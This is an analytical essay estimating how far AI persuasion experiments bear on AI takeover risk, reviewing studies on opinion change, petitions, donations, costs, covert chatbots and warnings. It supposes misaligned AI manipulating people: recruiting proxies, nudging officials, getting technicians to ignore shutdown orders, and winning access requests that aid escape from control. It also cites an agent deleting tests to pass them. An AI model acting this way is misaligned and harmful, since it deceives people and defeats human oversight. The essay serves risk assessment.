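# From measured AI persuasion effects to estimates of takeover risk

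## What has to be inferred, and from what

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a conversation with an AI system, or a text written by one, changes what people think or do. Most of it consists of survey experiments with large language models. Research on AI takeover examines whether an AI system whose goals conflict with human intentions could gain control over human institutions and keep it. Nobody can test this in an experiment, so researchers rely on arguments and scenarios. In many of these scenarios, the AI persuades people to help it, and the survey experiments are the closest available measurement of that ability.

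*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical experimental finding. After one chat with an AI about a political issue, British adults agreed with the AI's side by 9.4 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group did. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which argues for building AI systems without goals of their own, makes a typical takeover claim. It argues that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would need humans to act for it in the physical world, and that in a government or company with a strong hierarchy, influencing the leaders would suffice because they direct everyone else.

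No experiment has measured whether an AI can persuade people to help it take over. In the survey experiments on AI persuasion, researchers told the AI which position to argue for, participants risked nothing by agreeing, and the outcome was usually how much participants said they agreed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, calls the evidence on persuasion in real-world settings limited and adds that ethical concerns make realistic tests hard to run. Anyone estimating how much persuasion contributes to takeover risk therefore has to infer it.

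Some publications go directly from measured persuasion rates to societal risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical risk report on current models, defines successful persuasion as a significant shift in the opinion of a person or of another AI model. It lists success rates between 82 and 99 per cent for six systems and states that high success rates pose "substantial risks of societal-level manipulation". That may be true, but estimating the risk to a society from a success rate in test dialogues requires several other quantities, each supported by its own evidence.

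### Terms

The table gives the terms on which the inference depends. The definition of misalignment follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | A system with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society intend | An agent with orders to make a program pass its tests deletes the tests |
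| Takeover | A misaligned AI system, or a group of them, gains lasting control that humans can no longer reverse | An AI directs a state through officials who follow its orders, and nobody can now switch it off |
| Control group | The people in an experiment who do not receive the persuasion | Participants who chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic |
| Effect size | The average difference in an outcome between people who received the persuasion and the control group | Average agreement is 59 after the persuasive chat and 50 in the control group: an effect of 9 |
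| Scale point | One unit on a 0–100 scale of agreement | A participant who goes from 30 to 40 has moved ten scale points and still disagrees |
| Percentage point | A one-in-a-hundred change in the share of people who hold a view or take an action | Signatures rise from 20 to 30 in every hundred people: ten percentage points |
| Standard deviation (SD) | A measure of how widely opinions are spread, used to compare effects across different scales | Where the SD is 25 scale points, a ten-point shift is 0.4 SD |
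| Forced exposure | An experimental setting in which researchers pay or require participants to attend to the message | A survey panel member receives a fee for completing at least two turns of a chat |

Confusing scale points with percentage points causes the most trouble, partly because papers label both "pp". Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues use that label for their 9.4, which is a difference between average positions on an agreement scale. The same ten-point rise in average agreement among a hundred people can correspond to very different changes in the share of supporters. If everyone moves from 60 to 70, nobody changes sides. If ten people move from 0 to 100 and the other ninety stay where they were, the share of supporters rises by ten percentage points. If everyone moves from 45 to 55, the whole group crosses the midpoint and the share rises by a hundred percentage points. Comparing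 experiments is difficult for a similar reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tabulates seven of them, with outcomes that range from agreement with a policy to the error rate in a task, and warns that they measure their effects in different ways.

"Takeover" is narrower than "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system that had copied itself to servers all over the world might meet that definition without governing anything. "Takeover" also excludes coups in which a small group of people uses AI to seize a state, since humans end up in charge. Such coups are still relevant because they give some idea of how many collaborators a seizure of power requires.

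### The chain of inference

Six quantities lead from an experiment to an estimate of risk:

1. the change of opinion in the experiment;
2. the change of opinion under ordinary conditions;
3. the change in behaviour;
4. the number of people whose behaviour changes, and the positions they hold;
5. the effect on an institution;
6. the effect on the probability of takeover.

The experiments measure changes of opinion in the laboratory and, in a few cases, changes in behaviour that takes little effort. The rest of a takeover risk estimate has to come from other evidence or from assumptions.

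Ordinary conditions differ from the laboratory first in how much attention people pay. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues themselves doubt how far people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a paid survey. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, that being wrong has more serious consequences in real life than in a survey, and that people who meet competing views may give less weight to any one of them. The field discount is the fraction of the experimental effect that remains under these conditions. It can differ greatly between settings, because a stranger's political chatbot faces different competition for attention than an assistant that someone consults every day at work.

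An analyst cannot estimate the effect of AI persuasion on behaviour by multiplying its effect on attitudes by a constant, such as a discount for people doing less than they profess. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes alongside real acts such as signing a petition. In one of its two studies, AI conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD. Across the versions of the AI compared, it found no correlation between the effect on attitudes and the effect on signing. Signing a petition also differs from the acts in a takeover scenario. It takes a name and an email address, whereas handing over a password or ignoring a shutdown order may end a person's career or send them to prison.

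The next quantity to infer is how many people would take a specified costly action, and what positions they hold. The number is reach, meaning the people who actually see the message or enter the conversation, multiplied by yield, the fraction of those people who take the action. Position matters at least as much as number, since one system administrator might have more effect than a thousand new sympathisers without access to anything important. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, an analysis of how a small group could use AI to seize power, points out that coups have historically succeeded with just a few battalions. A seizure of power therefore doesn't require a shift in average opinion. But those plotters were human and could meet in person and count on existing loyalties, so it remains open whether an AI could assemble an equivalent force.

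Whether persuading someone changes an outcome depends partly on their institution, which can weaken the persuader's influence or pass it on in full. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a one-in-ten chance of persuading any given official, and that a certain order needs two signatures. If the officials judge independently, the chance of getting both signatures is one in a hundred. If the junior official signs whatever the senior one has signed, the chance is still one in ten. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* assumes something close to this kind of deference in its argument about strong hierarchies. Organisations that rely on separate approvals, audits and outside review try to keep judgments independent, but they fail if all the reviewers take advice from the same AI.

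The last quantity is the marginal contribution of persuasion, which is the probability of takeover with a persuasive capability minus the probability without it. If those probabilities were 3 per cent and 2 per cent (again invented figures), persuasion would contribute one percentage point, even if it featured in every successful scenario. The subtraction matters because a misaligned AI might have other means. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions hacking infrastructure and paying people to carry out tasks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists persuasion as one of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. According to that report, loss of control also requires a propensity to use such capabilities harmfully and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity. Persuasion adds little for an AI that could already seize what it needs by hacking, but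 it may determine whether an AI succeeds if all its plans depend on people's help.

Two further gaps affect the whole chain. The experiments isolate talk, whereas influence in takeover scenarios often combines talk with money, blackmail or an offer of technological advantage, so even a perfect measurement of argument would cover only part of the scenario. The experiments also test existing models, while takeover analyses concern later ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds about 1.6 scale points, with larger gains available from targeted training after that stage. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a much larger advantage, comparing it to that of an intelligent adult over a child. The experimental trend neither establishes nor rules out such an advantage, because nobody has observed a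 system that has it.

### Four routes from persuasion to power

The chain depends on whom the AI has to persuade. There are four main routes, and on each one persuasion can win help or weaken resistance.

One route is through mass opinion. An AI might shift a population's views enough to change an election or a policy, for instance towards looser AI regulation or more data centres. The relevant statistic is the mean effect, because small changes add up in a national vote and it hardly matters which voters change their minds. A campaign that reaches two million voters and changes the vote of one in 200 moves 10,000 votes. An average effect from an experiment is therefore a suitable starting point, though the analyst still has to convert scale points into votes and apply the field discount.

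Recruitment needs only a few willing helpers, so the average persuasion effect can be a badly misleading guide to it. For example, average agreement with some cause might rise by one point on a 100-point scale among a million people. If everyone moved by one point, the AI has probably gained no one who would take a risk for it. If 10,000 people moved by the full 100 points and the rest did not move at all, the average is the same, but there are now 10,000 converts. Recruitment depends on the tail of the distribution, the small group who respond much more strongly than everyone else. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* relies on this in its scenario of an AI that backs a "portfolio" of human proxies and concentrates on those who make progress.

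Rare responses to persuasion are hard to measure, even in large experiments. If one person in 100,000 would take some dangerous step after a conversation with a persuasive AI, an experiment with 77,000 participants would include, on average, fewer than one such person. The experiment by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues was about that size, and it did not test for such steps. Among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, a figure from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the same rate would mean 7,000 people. An experiment can therefore estimate the average effect very precisely and still leave the number of people who would take such a step almost unknown.

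A third route leads through people in decisive positions. A pivotal individual is someone whose decision or access can change the outcome, such as a head of government, the chief executive of an AI company or an engineer who can disable a safeguard. The relevant statistic is the probability that this person, in this post and with these advisers, takes the particular step that the AI wants. An average over thousands of survey participants is weak evidence for that probability, because the target may be more guarded than they are or may have spent months relying on the AI for advice. The probability of failure also matters, because a failed approach can have consequences. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that trying to persuade someone risks leaking part of the plan, but suggests that an AI could first build trust and then influence its target by small nudges.

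Collective action can also have tipping points. Many people will strike, protest or refuse an order only when enough others already do so. The number or share of others a person waits for is that person's threshold, and the statistic for this route is the distribution of thresholds across the group. Suppose ten technicians receive an improper instruction to leave an AI system running. Three will refuse whatever happens, and each of the other seven will refuse if at least three colleagues do, so all ten refuse. If the AI persuades one of the three firm refusers to wait until at least three colleagues refuse, only two firm refusers remain. That is too few to bring in anyone else, so the other eight comply. The AI has changed only one technician's threshold, and the group's average attitude to the instruction, as measured by a survey, might barely change.

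## Reading a persuasion experiment: what an effect size says about people and actions

In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers recruit adults from an online panel, ask how far they agree with a statement, and randomly assign them to a chat with a persuasive AI or to a control group. Everyone then rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average ratings is a fair estimate of the chat's effect. How well that estimate applies to other people depends on who took part, what the control group did, what the question was, and how soon after the chat the researchers asked it.

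### The average shift and what enlarges it

In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues applied this design to 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants earned their fee after two turns of chat, yet the average chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The mean effect of 9.4 scale points pools results from models ranging from those small enough for a laptop to the leading systems of early 2025. The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would achieve 15.9 points. Among people who disagreed at the outset, the average effect was 15.2 points and the estimate for the best combination was 26.5.

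Much of this effect doesn't require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues report that participants who only read a 200-word argument moved by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and by 6.9 when GPT-4.5 did. Chatting with the same models added another 2.9 and 3.6 points, so the short text had about two-thirds of the effect of a chat.

The table shows how much various changes to the AI added to its persuasive effect. Post-training is the training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text.

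| Change to the AI | Gain in scale points |
|---|---|
| A newer release of GPT-4o that differs from the older one only in post-training | 3.5 |
| An instruction to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be as persuasive as possible | 2.3 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-source models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.6 |
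| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Better post-training and instructions can therefore make an AI more persuasive without making it bigger. Adding a second model to pick its replies raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. The low figure for personalisation is easy to overinterpret, because the AI had only a participant's initial rating and their reasons for it, plus, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant that has handled someone's correspondence for a year would have far more information than any version of the experiment provided.

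The instruction to provide facts worked by getting the model to make many checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims didn't have to be true, and 62 per cent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under this instruction, against 78 per cent under other instructions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave the same instruction to later systems and found that it raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but nearly halved that of GPT-5. A forecast that relies on one persuasion technique may therefore not hold for the next generation of models.

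### The comparison behind the number

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI systems campaign for candidates in three national elections. In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, the AI argued for Kamala Harris in some chats and for Donald Trump in the rest. The main comparison is between these two groups of participants, with no neutral control group. They ended up 2.9 points apart on a scale from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump). The same comparison gave 10.0 points in Canada, where the candidates were Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 9.9 in Poland, where they were Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

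The Canadian and Polish figures are close to the 9.4 points in *Levers*, but they measure the difference between two audiences that heard opposite cases. If both sides were equally persuasive, each moved its audience by about five points in Canada and Poland and about one and a half in the United States.

The size of the effect also depends on the topic. Lin and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic substances. Among the 193 participants without extreme initial views, the group given arguments for the measure and the group given arguments against it ended up 22.7 points apart, nearly eight times the gap in the presidential experiment. Presumably most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump and Harris, but few had about psychedelics. This is a reason not to rely on the presidential figure for takeover scenarios, where an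 AI might ask for something its target has no settled view on, such as giving a piece of software access to another server.

Two of the projects compare AI with human persuasion. Chen and colleagues compared AI chats with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. When the issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, the video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chats raised it by 20.3. But the AI wrote a median of 614 words in the chats, far more than fits in a video that short, so the comparison can't show whether the AI was more persuasive or people were exposed to its case for longer.

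*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a like-for-like test. Across 18,978 conversations, participants chatted with an AI or a human without learning which. In the experiments on policy opinions, ordinary panel members moved their partners by 4.7 scale points, professional canvassers by 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and elite competitive debaters by 8.3. The AI systems moved theirs by about 13. After eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people who argued against the AI in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

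The AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This is good evidence that AI can outargue skilled people in writing, but it isn't evidence of unusual insight into human psychology. The advantage might shrink in a phone call or a meeting, where people can't take in 300 words almost instantly.

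### From scale points to people

An average shift of ten points can result from everyone moving ten points, or from one person in five moving fifty and the rest not moving. An experiment can't show directly which happened, because each participant either has the persuasive chat or doesn't, and nobody knows what the same person would have answered otherwise. Ratings from before the chat help, but people's ratings also change without any persuasion.

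Analysts often want to know how many people changed sides, which on a 0–100 scale means how many crossed the midpoint. The answer depends on where people started. Suppose 50 people support a policy with a rating of 70 and another 50 oppose it. The table shows how many opponents cross the midpoint under two patterns of movement that each have an average shift of ten points.

| Where the 50 opponents start | Crossings if all 100 people move ten points | Crossings if 20 opponents move fifty points |
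|---|---|---|
| All at 45 | 50 | 20 |
| Ten each at 5, 15, 25, 35 and 45 | 10 | 20 |
| All at 20 | 0 | 20 |

If everyone shifted slightly, the number of converts depends almost entirely on how many people were already close to the middle, whereas if a few people shifted a lot, it depends on how many of them started out opposed. Converting 9.4 points into a number of people therefore requires the starting distribution and some assumption about who moved.

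Some researchers count how many people switch sides. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. These are raw shares, so they include people who would have answered differently the second time anyway.

Chen and colleagues removed that part by subtracting the result in a placebo group. In their second experiment, the AI always argued against the participant's stated view. When it argued for a policy, the share of initial opponents who came to support the policy rose by 17 (Grok 4) to 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) percentage points. The effects were smaller, 8 to 12 points, when it argued against a policy. The paper labels these figures "scale points", but they are differences in shares of people, because the scale has just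 two values, support and no support.

The persuasion rate, a measure from the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, puts such results on a common footing. It is the number of people whom a message changes, as a share of those who received it and were not already convinced. If everyone in the treatment group receives the message and nobody in the control group does, the formula is

persuasion rate = (T − C) / (1 − C)

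where T is the share of the treatment group that holds the view afterwards and C is the share of the control group that does. The control group stands in for what the treated people would have thought without the message, so 1 − C is the share who still needed convincing. When only part of the treatment group receives the message, the analyst also divides by the difference in exposure between the groups.

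The chats about tuition fees raised support by 20.3 percentage points. Suppose that 40 per cent of the control group supported the policy. Support in the treatment group would then be 60.3 per cent, and the persuasion rate, which is the share of people won over among those who would not otherwise have supported the policy, would be 0.203 / 0.60, or 34 per cent. If 70 per cent of the control group had supported it, the same rise would give a persuasion rate of 0.203 / 0.30, or 68 per cent. The same effect can therefore correspond to very different persuasion rates, depending on how many people would have supported the policy without a chat.

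The persuasion rate is a net figure, so if an AI wins over ten people and puts off four, the formula counts six. It also treats someone who goes from 49 to 51 on an agreement scale the same as someone who becomes fervently committed. A persuasion rate of 34 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many people hold their new view strongly enough to act on it.

### How long the change lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the *Levers* experiments again after one month. GPT-4o retained 36 per cent of its immediate effect in one set of chats and 42 per cent in another. That leaves between three and four points of an initial nine.

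The contest with human experts had a longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants for their opinions again, a median of ten months after the chat. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The two follow-ups involve different models and issues, so combining them into one curve is risky. Still, if the AI's effect shrank by 60 per cent every month, almost none of it would remain after ten months, but about a seventh did. Most of the change seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts. The lasting part is also evidence against the suspicion that participants only said what the researchers wanted to hear, since such politeness should not last for most of a year.

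How long a persuasive effect must last depends on the AI's goal. Swinging an election requires opinions that hold until polling day, and a chat in spring might contribute little to a vote in winter. Someone who approves a request during the chat only has to be convinced for a minute. An assistant in daily use could also renew its influence before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or even increase it. That question is probably more important for takeover scenarios than how long the effect of a single chat with a stranger lasts.

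### From opinions to acts

A stated vote is closer to behaviour than a rating is. Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote if the election were held that day. In the United States, Harris's share was 3.1 percentage points higher after pro-Harris chats than after pro-Trump chats, and Trump's share was 2.2 points higher after pro-Trump chats than after pro-Harris chats. The corresponding effects were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki in the first round of the Polish election. Compared with participants' own answers before the chat, the gains were 2.1 and 1.4 points in the United States and 5.0 and 7.2 in Canada.

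These are intentions, which participants reported minutes after the chat. They knew the AI was trying to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and nobody checked how they voted. A shift in stated votes can also combine two effects. In the American data, the AI changed preferences mainly among supporters of the opposing candidate, and it made supporters of the candidate it argued for more likely to say they would turn out.

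The same split appeared with a real action. In petition experiments with 14,779 British adults, Hackenburg and colleagues found that opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. A recruiter's most promising targets may therefore be sympathisers who have never acted on their views. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss them, because their ratings have little room to rise.

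Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective style of argument at producing signatures. An AI instructed to supply facts raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, while one that could combine all the techniques, including concrete plans for when and how to act and a series of small commitments, raised it by 23.7. All the versions increased signing, though, and the differences between them were modest.

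The experiments detected no correlation between an AI version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they compared only 15 versions in one experiment and 8 in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderately strong correlation. The comparison also doesn't measure individuals, and people whose opinions changed may well have been more likely to sign than they would otherwise have been. The result does undermine the practice of ranking AI systems by their effect on opinions and assuming that the ranking holds for behaviour.

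The strongest behavioural result comes from an experiment in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus. Participants could donate any part of it to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6 per cent of the bonus.

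The paper gives these figures in percentage points, but they measure money given, about 21 pence and 7 pence per person, not the share of people who became donors. Part of the AI's lead over the canvassers came from larger gifts by people who would have given something either way. The share of participants who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. That difference is more useful for estimating recruits because it counts people who act. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier chats no longer had a detectable effect on what people gave.

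The donation result shows that AI can persuade people to act. People gave away money they could have kept, and they gave more after chatting with the AI than after chatting with professional persuaders. The result is much weaker evidence of how the effect changes when people have more to lose. In the petition experiments, where the AI was mainly seeking signatures, bonuses ranged from 50 pence to £4. Hackenburg and colleagues found that donations rose by 8 pence overall and by 12 pence where the bonus was £2 or £4. Participants could also earn money for the petition's sponsor by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The AI added 2.3 clicks on average, but that effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded one petition, on child poverty. No experiment in this group put anyone's savings, job or liberty at risk.

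Giving to Save the Children is also legal and harmless, and most people admire it. Someone whom an AI asks to leak a password or disable a safeguard has to overcome their own scruples and the fear of punishment, and may report the request. We can't estimate the effect on such acts by scaling down the donation effect, because the data include no act that people had moral or legal reasons to refuse.

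Experiments that ask people to do something easy may be a better guide to dangerous acts when those acts seem harmless to the person doing them. People are deterred by the effort and risk they can see. An employee who approves a routine-looking access request spends a few seconds on it and breaks no rule that they know of, even if the access later helps an AI escape control. If the AI can hide the purpose of the request, the employee's decision is more like signing a petition than joining a conspiracy.

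## What remains of the effect when people are free to ignore it

Persuasion experiments force exposure, so nearly everyone in the persuasion group hears the AI's case. Outside experiments, people can ignore the invitation, close the window or change the subject. In a 1992 book on public opinion, the political scientist John Zaller distinguished receiving a message from accepting it, since people can only accept or reject a message they have received. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI and objects that almost all earlier research measured only acceptance.

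The average effect on everyone a persuader tries to reach depends on both steps:

average effect = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

If a chat moves people by nine scale points but only one person in a hundred agrees to chat, the average effect on the people invited is 0.09 points. Measuring an effect a hundred times smaller with the same relative precision takes about 10,000 times as many participants, so a study of 1,500 people would need 15 million. This gives experimenters a practical reason to keep the share who receive the message close to 100 per cent.

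Payment also changes who takes part. People who would volunteer to discuss tuition fees with a chatbot may hold firmer views than paid participants, or they may be unusually open to new arguments. So even among people who start a chat, the effect on volunteers could differ from the effect measured in paid participants.

### What it costs to start a conversation

Chen and colleagues estimated what a campaign would pay for each voter it persuaded, first in a preprint of May 2025 and later in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. In their experiment, 5,198 people either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower tuition for illegal immigrants, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supports the policy, or watched an unrelated video. The chat and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. The cost model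 uses the 5-point lasting effect for both, so in the model a chat is no more persuasive than a video.

To find out what a chat costs, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting people. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, ran a second set offering $1 for doing so, and priced the same conversation on Prolific, a panel whose members are paid to take surveys.

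| Recruitment | Spending and response | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ads without payment | $200 for 55 conversations | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta ads offering $1 | $264 for 102 conversations | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | Participant's pay, fees and computing | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, because a lasting effect of 5 percentage points means one additional supporter for every twenty conversations. The term "persuaded voter" overstates the result, since the experiment measured support for a policy, not voting.

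The count of conversations is also generous, because it includes anyone who made at least one statement to the chatbot, whereas the typical participant in the experiment took four turns. Only 73 of the 102 people who came for the dollar made at least two statements. Counting only those people raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73.

For the video, Chen and colleagues assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 views, a figure practitioners gave them from the 2024 election. They also assumed that a video on YouTube would keep just 1 per cent of its experimental effect, because participants in the experiment had to watch it and were told to pay attention. That leaves an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one persuaded voter for every 2,000 views, at a cost of $100 per persuaded voter.

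On these figures, a chatbot is cheaper than advertising but much harder to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and chatting with all of them would yield 5,500 supporters. The Meta ads that offered $1 reached 8,253 people and produced the 73 conversations of two or more statements, fewer than one per hundred people reached. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 supporters. They add that even this may be too high, because a university ran the ads and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

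The same figures give the average effect on everyone who sees the ad. If 0.9 per cent of them go on to chat, and the chat has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, the average is 0.044 points, slightly less than the 0.05 points that Chen and colleagues assumed for a video. More than 99 per cent of the experimental effect disappears, assuming the chatbot is just as persuasive as it was in the experiment.

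### The assumption behind the ranking

The 1 per cent for videos comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners. Chen and colleagues asked them how much of the experimental effect would remain in YouTube ads that viewers can't skip. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 per cent, with a median of 14. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, reasoning that advertising often has minimal effects in the field and that experts are overconfident about what persuades. For the chatbot, they kept all of the experimental effect.

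The ranking depends on this difference in treatment. The first row of the table is the published estimate, and the other rows apply different discounts to the same prices.

| Share of the video's effect that remains | Share of the chatbot's effect that remains | Cost per voter, video | Cost per voter, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |
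| 1% | 1% | $100 | $4,800–$7,400 |

A conversation with the chatbot costs between 48 and 74 times as much as a view of the video, and the two had the same effect in the experiment. The chatbot is therefore cheaper for the same effect only if the share of its effect that remains when people are free to ignore it is at least 48 to 74 times as large as the video's. Even if the chatbot keeps its whole effect, the video is the better buy if the video keeps more than about 2 per cent of its own. The comparison also depends on the price of advertising, which was $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views in Google's own data. At that price, the video would cost at most $16 per voter even if it kept just 1 per cent of its effect.

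Applying the same discount to both may understate the chatbot's effect. Someone who has typed a reply has evidently received the message, whereas someone with an ad on the screen may be looking at their phone. The cost per conversation also already includes the money spent on people who ignored the invitation. But assuming that 100 per cent of the chatbot's measured effect remains is probably too high. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, they found the Prolific participants more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people who came through Meta.

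A more persuasive AI would change these costs less than the choice of discount does. In the later comparison of frontier models, chats about the same tuition policy had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video. If the lasting effect grew in proportion, a chatbot that kept its full effect would cost $32 to $49 per persuaded voter, several times the $7 for a video that keeps 14 per cent of its effect.

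### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A campaign has to buy attention, but an assistant that someone already uses every day does not. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much an assistant can do with that advantage. Kalla, who also worked on the cost model, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks:

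- One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It did so covertly.
- Another group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group also used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The group with only the unmodified chatbot shows how opinions change without any attempt at persuasion. The openly persuasive conversation shows how far the usual experiment would have moved similar people. Without that comparison, a small effect of the covert chatbot could mean that the topic was a bad choice or that the participants were unusually stubborn.

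Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. Kalla equates these with changes of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a question that allowed only support or opposition. The covert effect was about 9 per cent of the open one in standard deviations and about 5 per cent in percentage points. An effect that small is barely distinguishable from zero in an experiment with roughly a thousand people per group, assuming an even split.

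Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Kalla's result is the best available estimate of how much the effect on political opinions shrinks outside the laboratory, and it suggests that a forecaster should keep less than a tenth of the laboratory effect.

It is harder to say why so little of the effect remained. Suppose that only one user in ten mentioned economic policy, and that the chatbot shifted each of those users' views as much as an open conversation would have. The average shift across all users would be 0.036 SD. It would be the same if every user mentioned the policy and shifted a tenth as far. So the chatbot may have rarely had a chance to persuade, or it may have persuaded weakly when it did.

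This difference matters for takeover scenarios. Many people might go weeks without mentioning economic policy to a chatbot, but a systems administrator who works with an AI assistant probably discusses access rights with it all the time. If the covert chatbot failed for lack of openings, its failure is weak evidence about an AI whose aims are part of its user's daily work. The result would carry over much better if the chatbot failed because subtle remarks are weak.

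The experiment also tested only one economic policy, on which participants already had a view for the chatbot to argue against, and it measured attitudes but not risky acts. A more capable system might find chances to persuade that this chatbot missed, or steer the conversation towards its topic without arousing suspicion. The 0.034 SD effect is an average, so a few users could have changed their minds completely.

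### When people know what the chatbot is for

Kalla's result doesn't establish that open persuasion works better than hidden persuasion, because the two groups differed in how much persuasion they received as well as in what they knew about it. In experiments that keep the conversation the same and change only what people know, knowing its purpose makes people harder to persuade.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. They chose 60 policies on which earlier chats had been especially persuasive. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 scale points when participants saw no notice about the chatbot, and by about the same amount, 13.1 points, when a prominent label identified it as AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would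 argue for and the order to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent of participants knew they had talked to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this. Judging by this experiment, the rule does little to protect people from persuasion, because it doesn't require providers to disclose the chatbot's aim.

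A misaligned AI is unlikely to announce its intentions, so a warning that works without its cooperation would be more useful. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the chat, some participants read that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. Across the two experiments, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 37 to 60). One of the experiments also tested telling participants which side the AI would take, and this had no detectable additional effect. The warnings did not detectably lower people's trust in AI in general.

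A general warning could therefore protect people against an AI whose aims nobody knows. However, participants read the warning immediately before a single political chat, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people who see their notice repeatedly may stop paying attention to it. They also point out that their participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas some people in a real campaign might leave on learning the chatbot's purpose. Disclosure could then reduce both the number of people who receive the message and its effect on those who stay.

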